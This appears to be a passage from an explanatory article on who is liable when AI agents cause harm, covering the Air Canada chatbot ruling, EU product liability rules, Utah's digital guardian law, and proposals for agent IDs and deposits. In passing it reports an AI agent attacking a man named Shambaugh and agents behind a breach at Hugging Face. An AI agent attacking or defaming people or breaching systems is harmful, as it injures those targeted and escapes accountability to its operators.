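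Companies can't easily blame their own software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Alice might also have a claim against the company that made her agent, but terms of service often limit what customers can recover. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable when a defect injures someone or destroys their property or data. The rules apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, and don't cover purely financial losses, such as overpriced tickets.

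Utah's law offers another possible route by letting people name a "digital guardian" to use their digital ID for them. Businesses that accept the ID must deal with the guardian. A guardian must be a legal person, so software can't be one. A company that runs agents might qualify, depending on rules the state has yet to write, and it would then owe its customer the duty of loyalty.

All of this assumes that the injured party knows whom to pursue. Alice at least has a transaction with the concert site, but Shambaugh had no connection with the operator of the agent that attacked him, and a personhood credential wouldn't have revealed the operator's name.

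Some people therefore want agents to carry IDs that lead to an accountable party. Participants in an August 2026 workshop made such proposals, according to the newsletter AI Frontiers. Investigators traced the agents behind a breach at the AI company Hugging Face to OpenAI, but they might not manage it next time, also according to the newsletter. It would be easier to require an ID of companies like Meta and OpenAI, which have addresses, lawyers and customer records, than of people like Rathbun's operator, who run free software at home and could leave the ID off.

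A website can refuse or restrict agents that nobody vouches for. It could accept an agent if a known company takes responsibility for it, or if its anonymous owner puts down a deposit. A $50 deposit would cover spam or a missed delivery but very little of a defamation claim, so a site that lets agents publish accusations about named people has a much better reason to ask who owns them than a site that sells them tickets.
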